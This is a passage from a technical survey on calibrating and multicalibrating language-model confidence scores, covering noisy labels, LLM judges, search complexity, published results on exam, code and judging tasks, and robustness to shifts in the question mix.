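Suppose an annotator approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of a set of answers are right, the annotator approves 0.9 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of them. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 then looks 4 points overconfident. At 0.95 it looks 8.5 points overconfident, and at 0.5 it looks 5 points underconfident. A developer who adjusted the score to match these labels would make its calibration worse, and collecting more labels from the same annotator wouldn't help.

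Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how to remove this bias. If the annotator approves wrong answers at a rate a and right answers at a rate b, the corrected label is

(annotator's label − a) / (b − a).

In the example, the average corrected label is (0.76 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.8, as it should be. Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the noise, so at a score of 0.8 the developer needs about 2.3 times as many labels as with a perfect annotator. If the annotator approved only 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the developer would need about nine times as many.

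Majority votes reduce the bias but don't remove it. A majority vote of three such annotators who make mistakes independently would still make the score of 0.95 look about 2 points overconfident. If all three share the same misconception, voting hardly helps.

The developer can estimate a and b without knowing the correct labels if there are enough annotators. For two annotators, Hanada and Futami split the answers into a high-score and a low-score half. The six unknowns are two approval rates for each annotator and the accuracy in each half. The six observable rates are, for each half, how often the first annotator approves, how often the second does, and how often both do. The method works if accuracy differs between the halves, each annotator approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and the annotators' mistakes are independent given the correct label. It also assumes that error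 rates don't change with the score. Difficult questions that fool everyone would violate these conditions.

#### Language models as judges

Language models can label answers much more cheaply than people, but their errors often follow patterns that matter for groups. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three known biases of models that judge between two answers. They may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because a model from their own family wrote it.

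In the running example, the assistant has 80% confidence in medicine and is right 70% of the time. Suppose a judge recognises every right answer but also accepts a third of the wrong medical ones, perhaps because they are long and sound professional. It then approves 80% of medical answers, which matches the assistant's confidence, so the audit shows no overconfidence. If the judge makes no mistakes in geography, the audit will still show the underconfidence there. The developer would then raise confidence in geography and leave it unchanged in medicine.

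Human labels can help correct for the judge's errors. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), confidence intervals computed without correcting for a substantially biased judge's errors never contained the true value, while the methods that used human labels to correct for them reached their stated coverage. The study leaves open how to treat judges whose error rates vary with the question, as in the medical example. Until this is resolved, a developer should check the judge against people separately in each important domain.

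*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable with few human labels, and that a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. So a new version of the assistant may need a new set of human labels.

The best way to divide those checks between right and wrong answers depends on how often the judge errs on each. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives an approximate rule for accurate judges. If the judge approves 80% of answers and errs equally often on right and wrong ones, the best set to check has about four right answers for each wrong one, much like a random sample. If the judge errs four times as often on wrong answers as on right ones, the best ratio is two to one.

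The judge can also be multicalibrated. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* corrects a judge's confidence using embeddings of the question and the two answers. The correction can remove a bias towards long answers even if the embeddings don't record length, as long as they capture where the judge goes wrong. Giving the correction a group directly, such as "the first answer is longer", removes this dependence on the embeddings. On five benchmarks, the method reduced calibration error for named and unnamed groups and made the judge more accurate.

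Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the assistant is as good as the judge, using the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision. The savings in their experiments were smaller.

#### Weak labels

Sometimes a developer has information about correctness but no complete labels. Futami and Ishida give one method for several such situations, including the one described earlier, where the developer has a sample of right answers, an unlabelled sample and the overall accuracy. The method also works with two unlabelled samples that have known, different shares of right answers, or with right answers that each come with a probability of being right. It expresses each group's calibration error in terms of quantities the developer can observe, so a correction algorithm can use estimates of that error in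 place of ordinary labels.

In experiments, estimates from weak labels could track those from full labels. Correcting with weak labels could improve calibration even for predictors trained on full labels. But the unlabelled sample and the sample with known right answers both have to be large, since more unlabelled data can't make up for having too few right answers.

The main risk is a wrong assumption about the overall shares. In the running example, the method estimates that 35% of all answers are both medical and right, 5 points fewer than the score predicts. If the developer believes that 90% of answers are right when 80% are, the estimate rises to 39.4%. The shortfall shrinks to 0.6 points, and the score's 10-point overconfidence in medicine looks like about 1 point. A random sample of a few hundred fully labelled answers would catch a mistake this large.

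### Searching through many groups

Adding groups requires few extra labels but can require much more computation. With twenty yes-or-no properties, allowing combinations of any length instead of exactly four raises the number of groups from 77,520 to about 3.5 billion. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which doubles from 11 to 22. A program that checks every group, as the basic algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues does, would take 45,000 times as long.

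A faster method would have to find a miscalibrated group without checking them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this is essentially as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, a standard problem in learning theory. The learner gets cases with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that some rule in a given class predicts the labels a little better than chance, say 55% of the time instead of 50%. It has to find any rule that also beats chance, even if only by 1 point. The problem is called "agnostic" because no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" because a small advantage is enough.

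A weak agnostic learner helps with multicalibration by finding errors in the confidence scores. Among answers with a score of 0.8, each right answer has an error of 0.2 and each wrong one has an error of −0.8. If confidence is too low in some group, the errors there are positive on average, so group membership helps to predict them. The learner must then find a rule that also helps to predict them. The rule may not correspond to any of the groups, but moving the scores in the direction it indicates still brings them closer to the truth.

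Multicalibration also solves the learning problem. Suppose half of all labels are "yes", but the rate is 55% in one group and 45% outside it. A score that is multicalibrated for this group can't be 0.5 for everyone, because that would be too low in the group. The score has to be related to the labels, so a learner can turn it into a rule that predicts them better than chance.

Agnostic learning is computationally hard. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some classes must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of groups, even though the labels needed grow only with the logarithm of that number. Practical methods such as boosted trees search quickly but aren't guaranteed to find every group in the class.

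### What an optimizer can do

Okoroafor's paper, from October 2026, examines what is possible if the hard search is available as a tool. This tool, an *ERM oracle* (for empirical risk minimization), takes a list of cases with positive or negative weights and returns the group rule that agrees best with those weights. The multicalibration algorithm is not given a list of groups and can only call the oracle.

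The newer method needs about d/ε³ labels and d/ε⁶ calls, whereas earlier methods of this type needed at least 1/ε⁷ labels. For the embedding-based groups with d = 21, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 requires roughly 21,000 labels and 21 million calls. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 raises these to roughly 21 million labels and 21 trillion calls, so the result currently matters more for theory than for practical budgeting.

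An algorithm that can go through all the groups needs only d/ε² + 1/ε³ labels, which is 3,100 at a tolerance of 0.1. Okoroafor proved that the extra labels are unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε and the learner makes a reasonable number of calls to the optimizer. In the hard example, a few groups would reveal the pattern the learner needs, but the class also contains a huge number of random groups. For any query, some random group fits at least as well, and the optimizer returns that one, so the learner has to find the pattern from labelled answers.

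For an auditor, measuring a given score's largest error in any group can be harder than learning a multicalibrated score. To find the worst group, the auditor has to choose a group and also decide, for each score value, whether to look for overconfidence or underconfidence. With m score values there are 2^m combinations, and each takes a call to the optimizer. Under the standard assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, Okoroafor proved that for some classes no efficient algorithm can even approximate the error closely, although the optimizer itself is fast for those classes. Learning can be easier because the learner can choose a score whose errors it can control.

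The proof starts from the well-known hard problem of splitting a network's points into two sets so that as many links as possible run between the sets. Each point becomes a score value, and putting it in one set or the other corresponds to looking for overconfidence or underconfidence at that value.

An auditor can often keep the search manageable by using few score values. The search takes 1,024 calls with ten values, but would take about 10³⁰ with 100. Another option is to audit swap multicalibration, which is easier because the auditor can pick the worst group separately at each value. With m score values, this takes only 2m calls, or 200 for 100 values, although it needs more labels. A third option is to estimate the ordinary multicalibration error to within a factor of √m, which takes fewer than 4m calls. If there is only a short list of named groups, the auditor can check them one by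 one.

### The cost of each answer

Labelling is mostly done once, but the assistant has to work out the groups again for every answer it gives. An embedding takes little computation, and a rule such as "asks for a number" may need only a simple program. Groups based on written reasoning usually need a second model, which can't start until the first has finished.

Suppose 50,000 human labels cost $250,000, at $5 each. If the assistant gives a million answers a day and the second model, which finds the groups, adds a tenth of a cent to each, the extra cost is $1,000 a day. After 250 days, the developer has spent as much on finding the groups as on the labels.

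Developers can reduce this computation by evaluating only the groups that the final correction uses. The audit may cover hundreds of groups, but if only twelve appear in the list of patches, the assistant needs to check only those. In the running example, the four patches depend on two questions, whether the topic is medicine and whether the user wants a number. The program can also skip any patch whose score value doesn't match the answer's current score.

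Scores with strong theoretical guarantees can take much more computation to run. Okoroafor's randomized score picks one of many simple predictors for each answer, and each predictor uses about 1/ε³ group rules, where ε is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,000 rules per answer, which is feasible if each rule is a short calculation on an embedding, but not if each rule requires querying a second model.

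## What correction has achieved on language models

Correcting a language model's raw confidence scores nearly always improves them, even with plain calibration, which needs far fewer labelled answers than multicalibration. Comparing a score corrected with groups against the same score corrected without them shows what the groups add. In published experiments, the difference is tiny on exam questions and often large on computer code.

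### Exam questions

In 2024 Detommaso and colleagues tested four open models, all small by current standards: Flan-T5-base, Bloomz (about 7 billion parameters), Mistral (about 7 billion) and StableBeluga (13 billion). The starting score was the probability the model gave to "True", relative to "False", when it was asked whether an answer was correct. The researchers fitted each correction on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

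They compared two corrections without groups and two with groups. The plain corrections were *linear scaling*, which is much like Platt scaling, and *histogram binning*, which replaces each score value with its observed accuracy. The group corrections were regression on group indicators, in its logistic version, and IGLB, the patching method with larger cells and early stopping. Both used clusters of similar questions as groups. These are the average Brier scores over the four models:

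| Question set | Raw score | Linear scaling | Histogram binning | Group regression | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.224 | 0.225 |
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.242 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.202 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |

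On MMLU, linear scaling reduced the Brier score from 0.3045 to 0.2281 and group regression reduced it to 0.2239, so linear scaling achieved 95% of the improvement without using groups. The remaining 0.004 was the largest margin by which the better group method beat the better method without groups on any of the six datasets.

On MathQA, all four corrections had the same accuracy, 77.8%, in predicting whether answers were right. This is probably because the models got only about 22% of the questions right, so nearly all the corrected scores were below 0.5. Giving every answer a score of about 0.22 would also produce a Brier score of 0.173, so none of the corrections usefully separated right answers from wrong ones.

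A better starting score seems to have helped more than groups did. The researchers also tried the probability the model gave to its chosen option, relative to the other options. With linear scaling alone, this score reached 0.2076 on MMLU, lower than the True/False score reached with any correction. The answers themselves may explain part of the difference, because the highest-scoring option counted as the model's answer.

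Results by subject follow the same pattern. Language models sorted the MMLU questions into groups, and the researchers measured the mean squared calibration error in the true subjects. In law, IGLB lowered this error from 0.1263 to 0.0085, reducing the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 36 percentage points to 9. Linear scaling lowered the error to 0.0096, a gap of about 10 points, and the difference from IGLB is well within the spread across the four models.

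IGLB had a lower average error than linear scaling in all 16 subjects, so its advantage is probably real, though small. The mean error across subjects was 0.091 for the raw score, 0.027 after linear scaling and 0.023 after IGLB. IGLB's improvement over linear scaling was among the largest in security, where the error fell from 0.038 to 0.024. In the "miscellaneous" subject, both corrections made the error slightly worse than the raw score's.

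Groups can help more on exam questions if they provide new information, as the groups based on written reasoning did in Fedorova and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B.

### Text classifiers

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on models for tables, images and text. The text models were classifiers, not assistants, and the largest models had 90 million parameters. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups. The main measure was the worst group's calibration error, calculated with a smoothed form of ECE that needs no bins.

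On tabular data, models that were already calibrated overall tended to be calibrated within the groups too. For simple neural networks, multicalibration did not significantly improve the worst group's error on most of these datasets. It helped badly calibrated models, but *isotonic regression*, a plain calibration method that fits the best non-decreasing curve from score to accuracy, often did too. For one badly calibrated model on the MEPS dataset, multicalibration lowered the worst group's error from 0.287 to 0.104, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.122.

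The two published results for text point in opposite directions:

| Task and model | Worst group, uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Classifying Amazon reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

The groups were texts that contained particular words, such as "Muslim" or "Black" in comments and "book" or "food" in reviews. Plain calibration did better on comments even though it ignored these groups. Patching did much better on reviews, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%, while isotonic regression lowered it to 86.3%. Across all six experiments on text and images, patching improved the worst group's error in five and isotonic regression improved it in four.

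Hansen and colleagues recommend first trying isotonic regression, which runs quickly and has no settings to tune, and then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. The multicalibration algorithms took one to two hours on 100,000 examples, and many of the settings tried gave no improvement over the uncorrected model.

They also tested whether a developer could correct a model with its own training data. Sometimes this worked about as well as using fresh data, but on a credit default dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. A developer who corrects an assistant with published exam questions runs a similar risk. If the assistant saw those questions in training, it will probably be more accurate on them than on new ones, and the correction will set its confidence too high.

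### Computer code

Groups have made a much larger difference for generated code. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) tested three open models: Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, GPT-OSS with 20 billion, and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote ten solutions to each of 5,714 problems, and a solution counted as right if it passed all its unit tests. The confidence score before correction was the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, including its reasoning. The groups were based on programming language, length and complexity.

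The study reports the *Brier skill score*, which compares a score with a constant equal to the overall accuracy a:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (a × (1 − a))

A perfect score gets 1, the constant gets 0, and anything worse than the constant is negative.

| Benchmark | Model | Raw score | Better plain method | Group regression (linear) | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | −0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
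| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | −2.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek distillation | −1.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | −0.24 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | −0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| McEval | DeepSeek distillation | −0.67 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

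Both group methods beat Platt scaling and histogram binning in all eight cases. IGLB lowered the Brier score by 3% to 69% compared with the better plain method. The same algorithm had lowered it by only about 1% on MMLU.

The largest gain, for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, probably arose because GPT-OSS failed mostly by producing no usable code, and a group for very short outputs would catch many of those failures. A developer could achieve much the same by giving low confidence to any response without code, so the gains for the other two models are better evidence that correction helps.

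Group regression is designed only for multiaccuracy, but it did about as well as IGLB, which had the better skill score in five cases to group regression's three. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching average confidence to accuracy in each group, which takes less data than calibrating every score value.

Differences between programming languages explain much of the gain. For Qwen3-Coder's solutions in Rust on McEval, the mean squared calibration error was 0.556 for the raw score, 0.250 after Platt scaling and 0.036 after IGLB. These correspond to typical gaps of 75, 50 and 19 points. In Lua, IGLB did no better than Platt scaling, with an error of 0.033 against 0.031. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, so the figures for single languages are rough. Used alone, language groups helped most and complexity groups least, but using all three kinds of group worked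 best.

A developer who looked only at overall ECE could have chosen the wrong correction. In a separate LiveCodeBench test that excluded responses without code, Campos and colleagues found that histogram binning gave Qwen3-Coder an ECE of 0.050, lower than IGLB's 0.069. But IGLB had a skill score of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for binning, because its confidence scores distinguished right from wrong solutions much better.

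### Claims in long answers

A long answer can contain both right and wrong claims, so one confidence score for the whole answer is of limited use. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had language models write biographies, then split the text into individual claims and gave each claim its own score. They defined groups by attributes of the person described, such as gender.

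Standard calibration worked well over all claims but, unlike in the exam results, left errors within groups that matter in their own right. Adding the groups to histogram binning or Platt scaling consistently improved calibration within them, and also improved it over all claims.

Liu and Wu also studied a different guarantee, that every claim left in a biography is correct. Calibrating single claims doesn't guarantee this. If a biography has 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. *Conformal prediction* provides the guarantee by removing claims whose confidence falls below a cut-off. For each biography in the calibration set, it finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are right. It then picks a cut-off high enough for, say, 90% of those biographies, and applies it to new ones.

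The 90% is again an average. If two-thirds of the biographies are about national leaders and one-third are about local politicians, the 90% could consist of 95% error-free biographies in the first group and 80% in the second. The group version repeatedly finds the group with the largest gap between its rate and the target, weighted by the group's size, and resets the cut-off for its members. This too improved results within groups while keeping the overall guarantee.

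Claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, as do answers to different wordings of the same question, so developers should consider the number of biographies as well as the number of claims when they plan their labelling.

### Models that judge answers

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tests models that compare two answers and output a confidence that the first is better. On four of the five datasets, the correct label is the answer people preferred. On the fifth, RewardBench, it is the answer people verified as correct. The main judge is Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta.

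The method, CaLLM, uses MCGrad's boosted trees to correct the judge's confidence. Their inputs are that confidence and up to 32 numbers that summarise how the embeddings of the two answers differ. The study compared CaLLM with plain calibration and with older group methods, including IGLB, which used clusters of similar comparisons as groups. The table gives log loss and the multicalibration error, in percent, for groups defined by which answer is longer. Because of how this error is scaled, it is useful mainly for comparing methods.

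| Dataset | Comparisons | Log loss: Platt / IGLB / CaLLM | Length error: Platt / IGLB / CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 0.63 / 0.62 / 0.57 | 18.6 / 16.9 / 5.6 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 9.5 / 8.7 / 4.5 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 0.63 / 0.63 / 0.61 | 11.7 / 11.6 / 7.5 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 0.30 / 0.30 / 0.21 | 10.3 / 11.2 / 5.2 |
| MTBench | 709 | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.41 | 18.5 / 19.3 / 13.5 |

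IGLB was hardly better than Platt scaling, probably because clustering by content doesn't separate pairs whose first answer is longer from pairs whose first answer is shorter. CaLLM did much better, even without using length groups. Adding those groups reduced its error further on every dataset, to 2.8 on PKU and 4.0 on PPE. This supports the earlier advice to name any group that matters.

CaLLM also raised the accuracy of the judge's verdicts from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. But these gains can't all be credited to multicalibration. Unlike Platt scaling, which uses only the judge's confidence, CaLLM also uses the content of the answers and learns from thousands of labels which kinds of answer people prefer. The study did not compare CaLLM with an ordinary classifier trained on the same inputs, which might have achieved much of the improvement.

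The study reports no significant miscalibration in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, but its threshold for significance is very lenient. An error counts as significant only if it exceeds 4.71 times the sampling noise, which would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tests. Under the usual 5% standard for a single group, the threshold is about 2.5 times the noise, and CaLLM's error exceeded that in 10 of the 14 combinations. Each figure is for the worst of several groups, which raises it a little, but some bias clearly remained.

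Developers can use the method on models they can reach only through an API. With embeddings from a separate small model, CaLLM still had a lower error than the uncorrected judge and the four tested methods for reducing judges' biases in 10 of 14 cases. The length error on PKU was somewhat higher, at 7.4.

### Corrections that did worse than plain calibration

The basic patching algorithm has performed poorly unless carefully tuned. It did worse than plain calibration in nearly all of Detommaso and colleagues' tests and in seven of the eight cases that Campos and colleagues studied. For GPT-OSS on MultiPL-E, it raised the skill score only from −2.07 to −1.86, while Platt scaling reached 0.07.

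The algorithm's tolerance is a more likely cause of such a small change than overfitting, which would not explain it. The algorithm sets the tolerance to one divided by the number of score values, so with 20 values it is 0.05. Patching stops once each group's squared error, multiplied by the group's share of answers, is below the tolerance. A group with half the answers can then still have a typical gap of 32 points. Hansen and colleagues got good results from a version of the same algorithm on text and images, but only after searching through many settings.

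The logistic version of group regression did worse than both plain methods in six of the eight code experiments, although it had worked well on exam questions. It was still good at predicting which solutions were right. For Qwen3-Coder on McEval, its accuracy was 77.1%, the highest of any method, but its skill score was only 0.04, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would have missed how unreliable its probabilities were.

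On MTBench, with 709 comparisons, even Platt scaling seemed to raise the length error from 16.2 to 18.5, though it improved log loss. The uncertainty in these figures is about as large as the increase, so a dataset this small is not enough to determine which correction is best for a group.

### How large a gain to expect

Correcting confidence by group helps most when answers with the same score differ greatly in accuracy between groups. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-Coder's confidence was still off by about 50 points in Rust, which left a large error for a correction by programming language to remove. Plain calibration is enough when the score is wrong by a similar amount in every group, which seems to be roughly the case for the exam questions.

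The language models named in this section are all open and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size on the leading commercial models. The audits described earlier found that those models still make errors that vary by domain, so there is something to correct. But they may start with more informative scores, and many don't give developers the token probabilities that served as the starting score for code.

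The size of the calibration set determines how small a gap is worth correcting. Suppose an assistant covers 16 separate domains and uses ten score values, which makes 160 cells, and its accuracy is around 80%. Patching a cell removes its squared gap but adds estimation error. Over all the cells, that error raises the Brier score on new answers by about 160 × 0.8 × 0.2 / N, or 25.6 / N, where N is the number of labelled answers. Patching every cell breaks even when this equals the gain:

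| Typical gap left by plain calibration | Possible gain in Brier score | Labelled answers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 64,000 |
| 7 points | 0.0049 | 5,200 |
| 20 points | 0.0400 | 640 |

These numbers are only a guide, since methods such as IGLB pool cells and stop early. But they help explain why a large dataset isn't always necessary. CaLLM improved log loss more on RewardBench, which has only 3,000 comparisons, than on any other dataset.

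A developer with fewer labels can shift all the scores in a domain by the same amount, as group regression does. This requires estimating 16 numbers instead of 160, so the correction starts to help with a tenth as many labels, provided the gap is similar at every score value in a domain. Linear group regression worked well on code, which suggests that this shift is often a good first step after plain calibration.

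The same reasoning gives a test for a single cell. The observed gap between confidence and accuracy is partly noise, and correcting it adds about as much noise again, so the expected gain is the squared gap minus 2a(1 − a)/n, where a is the cell's accuracy and n is its number of labelled answers. For a cell with an observed gap of 10 points, 80% accuracy and 50 answers, the expected gain is 0.010 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, so the correction should help. With 20 answers, it is 0.010 − 0.016 = −0.006, so the developer should leave the score alone or collect more labels.

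## Keeping the guarantee when the questions change

The guarantee for a score that passes an audit holds only for questions distributed like those in the calibration set, and users' questions change over time. In *covariate shift*, the mix of questions changes but the assistant's accuracy on each kind stays the same, as when a hospital adopts the assistant and medical questions become most of its traffic. The relation between question and correctness can also change, as when new dosing guidelines make a once-correct answer wrong. Multicalibration protects against many covariate shifts, but not against this second kind of change.

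### A new mix of questions

In the running example, the assistant is right on 70% of medical questions and 90% of geography questions. If medicine grows from 50% to 90% of traffic, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72%. The plain score is still 0.8 for every answer, so it is now 8 points too high. The score corrected by domain is 0.7 for medicine and 0.9 for geography, so its average also falls to 0.72, and it stays right without any new labels.

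This works whenever reweighting the groups turns the old mix into the new one. Let w(x) be the new frequency of a pair x divided by its old frequency. In the example, w is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for medicine and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for geography. In general, suppose w(x) = Σ c(g) × g(x), with one number c(g) for each group. Then

E_new[y − f(x)] = E_old[w(x) × (y − f(x))]

= Σ c(g) × E_old[g(x) × (y − f(x))].

The first line holds because the relation between question and correctness hasn't changed. Each term in the second line is c(g) times a group's multiaccuracy error, which is at most ε in size. Average confidence is therefore off by at most ε × Σ |c(g)|, or 2ε in the example. The bound weakens as traffic concentrates in smaller groups. If all traffic moves to a group that made up 1% of the calibration set, c(g) is 100, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which any confidence between 0 and 1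 would meet.

Multiaccuracy is enough to keep average confidence equal to accuracy when the mix of questions changes, but keeping each score value accurate takes multicalibration, as the earlier four-cell assistant shows. Its answers at 0.8 were right 70% of the time in medicine and 90% in geography, which averaged to 80% under the original mix. With medicine at 90% of traffic, answers at 0.8 are right 72% of the time and answers at 0.6 are right 68% of the time. Average confidence still equals accuracy, at 70%, but the score no longer has plain calibration. A multicalibrated score would have kept it, because the same two-line argument applies separately to the answers at each score value.

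The groups also have to capture the property that changes. Suppose medicine stays at half of traffic in the running example, but questions that ask for a number grow from 50% to 80% of medical questions. Accuracy in medicine falls to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%, while the score corrected by domain is still 0.7. A score that matched the accuracy in each of the four cells would average 0.64 on medical questions.

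*SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records meet a given criterion, and reports errors that a new mix of criteria would expose. Across 1.66 million pairs of record and criterion, the system's probabilities added up to 1.01 times the number of matches. But they added up to 2.26 times that number for criteria that fewer than 1% of records met, and 0.90 times for criteria that more than 20% met. If users began to ask mostly about rare criteria, the estimated total would be far too high.

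### Universal adaptability

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) develops this argument for surveys. To estimate an average in one population from data on another, researchers often use *propensity scores*, which estimate how likely each kind of person is to come from one population rather than the other. They then reweight the data to match, and must estimate new scores for each new population. A predictor is *universally adaptable* if averaging its predictions over any new population is nearly as accurate as the best reweighting in a chosen class.

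Kim and colleagues proved that a predictor has this property if it is multiaccurate for all the weights in the class. If the class contains the true weights, the error is at most the predictor's tolerance. Otherwise the bound also includes the distance between the true weights and the closest ones in the class.

They tested this by using one US health survey to estimate 15-year mortality in another. The first survey had twice the share of people aged 75 or over, and its mortality rate was 27.7%, compared with 17.6% in the second. The table gives the size of each method's error in percentage points.

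| Method | Everyone | Women | Ages 18 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first survey's rate | 10.10 | 8.63 | 1.57 |
| Reweight by propensity score | 2.37 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Random forest, a standard predictor | 1.11 | 2.43 | 6.03 |
| Random forest trained on reweighted data | 0.35 | 1.89 | 5.18 |
| Random forest corrected for multiaccuracy | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

Most of the improvement came from having a predictor at all, and the correction then halved the remaining error. The correction also lowered the forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, all except people aged 75 or over. The corrected forest still predicted mortality poorly for the youngest group, where actual mortality was only 2.2%.

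A second experiment, on voter turnout, exaggerated the differences between two populations. A correction based on decision trees had a small error when a tree also described the difference between the populations, but a considerable error when a logistic formula described it. In Ye and Li's more general theory, a correction carries over to a new population to the extent that the corrections the algorithm has learned, or sums of them, can represent the weights. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from estimating averages to making predictions and estimating uncertainty in new populations.

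### Estimating how common something is

People increasingly use language models to measure how common something is, such as the share of an assistant's answers that are right. The usual method corrects the count for the model's known error rates, but those rates can change with the mix of questions. The judge in the earlier example accepts every right answier, a third of the wrong medical answers and none of the wrong geography answers. In the original mix, it accepts 50 of 200 wrong answers, or 25%. When medicine makes up 90% of traffic, it accepts 90 of 280 wrong answers, or 32%, and 81% of all answers. A developer who corrects for the old rate would estimate accuracy at (0.81 − 0.25)/0.75 = 74.7%, but it is actually 72%.

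Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, proved that multicalibration is enough to avoid this bias when only the mix changes. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the change, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in two applications to real data, one estimating employment rates across US states from census survey data and the other using a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They stress that the calibration data should cover the main features in which the new populations may differ. For example, a calibration set with no Spanish questions can't show how reliable the assistant is in Spanish.

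### When accuracy itself changes

Suppose new guidelines lower the assistant's accuracy in medicine from 70% to 55%. The corrected score stays at 0.7, and reweighting the old answers can't reveal the drop because their labels reflect the old accuracy. The first line of the derivation no longer holds. A new version of the assistant can cause the same problem if the same confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy.

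In one well-studied case, the overall rate of right answers changes, but right and wrong answers each look the same as before. The odds of being right change by the same factor for every answer. If accuracy in a group falls from 70% to 50%, the odds that an answer is right fall from 7:3 to 1:1, so an answer scored 0.9 is now right only 79% of the time. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that when rates change differently across groups, scores are off by different amounts in each group. In its experiments, a change in rates widened the difference in average error between two demographic groups for every method. A formula can correct the scores if the new rates are known and right and wrong answers do look the same as before, but *SignalCount* reports that the standard formula overcorrected in both directions, so the developers left it out.

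Whether a change counts as a new mix or a new relation depends partly on what the developer records. In the example where more medical questions asked for a number, a developer who recorded only the subject would see accuracy in medicine fall from 70% to 64% for no apparent reason. A developer who also recorded the type of question would see that only the mix had changed.

An adversary can break the guarantee by choosing which questions to ask. Someone who finds 50 medical questions that the assistant answers wrongly with a confidence score of 0.7 can ask only those, and accuracy drops to zero. Only the mix of questions has changed, but the new mix was selected for wrong answers, and no usable group can capture that selection.

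### Updating after every labelled answer

*Online multicalibration* makes no assumption about how questions arise. It updates the score as labels come in. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, use the standard protocol, which repeats four steps:

1. A question-and-answer pair arrives, and the algorithm works out its groups.
2. The algorithm assigns a probability to each possible score.
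3. It draws a score at random from those probabilities.
4. The correctness label arrives.

An adversary may see the probabilities from step 2 before choosing the label, but not the score drawn in step 3. If the adversary could see the score, no algorithm could succeed, because the adversary could make every answer scored 0.5 or higher wrong and every other answer right. Each score would then be off by at least 0.5.

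The error after T rounds is

max over g in G of Σ |Σ g(x(t)) × (y(t) − v)|,

where the outer sum runs over the score values v and the inner one over the rounds t in which the score was v. This is the earlier multicalibration error multiplied by T, because it adds errors up instead of averaging them.

The algorithm records the error at each score value in each group. Suppose medical answers scored 0.7 have been right less than 70% of the time so far, and those scored 0.6 more than 60%. For the next medical answer, the algorithm can pick one of these two scores at random, with equal probability. If the answer is right, the expected error shrinks at 0.7 and grows at 0.6, and if it is wrong, the reverse happens. Either way, the two effects nearly cancel, and the gap between the scores limits the remainder. When groups overlap, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with larger past errors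 and solves a small optimisation problem to find suitable probabilities.

### How fast the error grows

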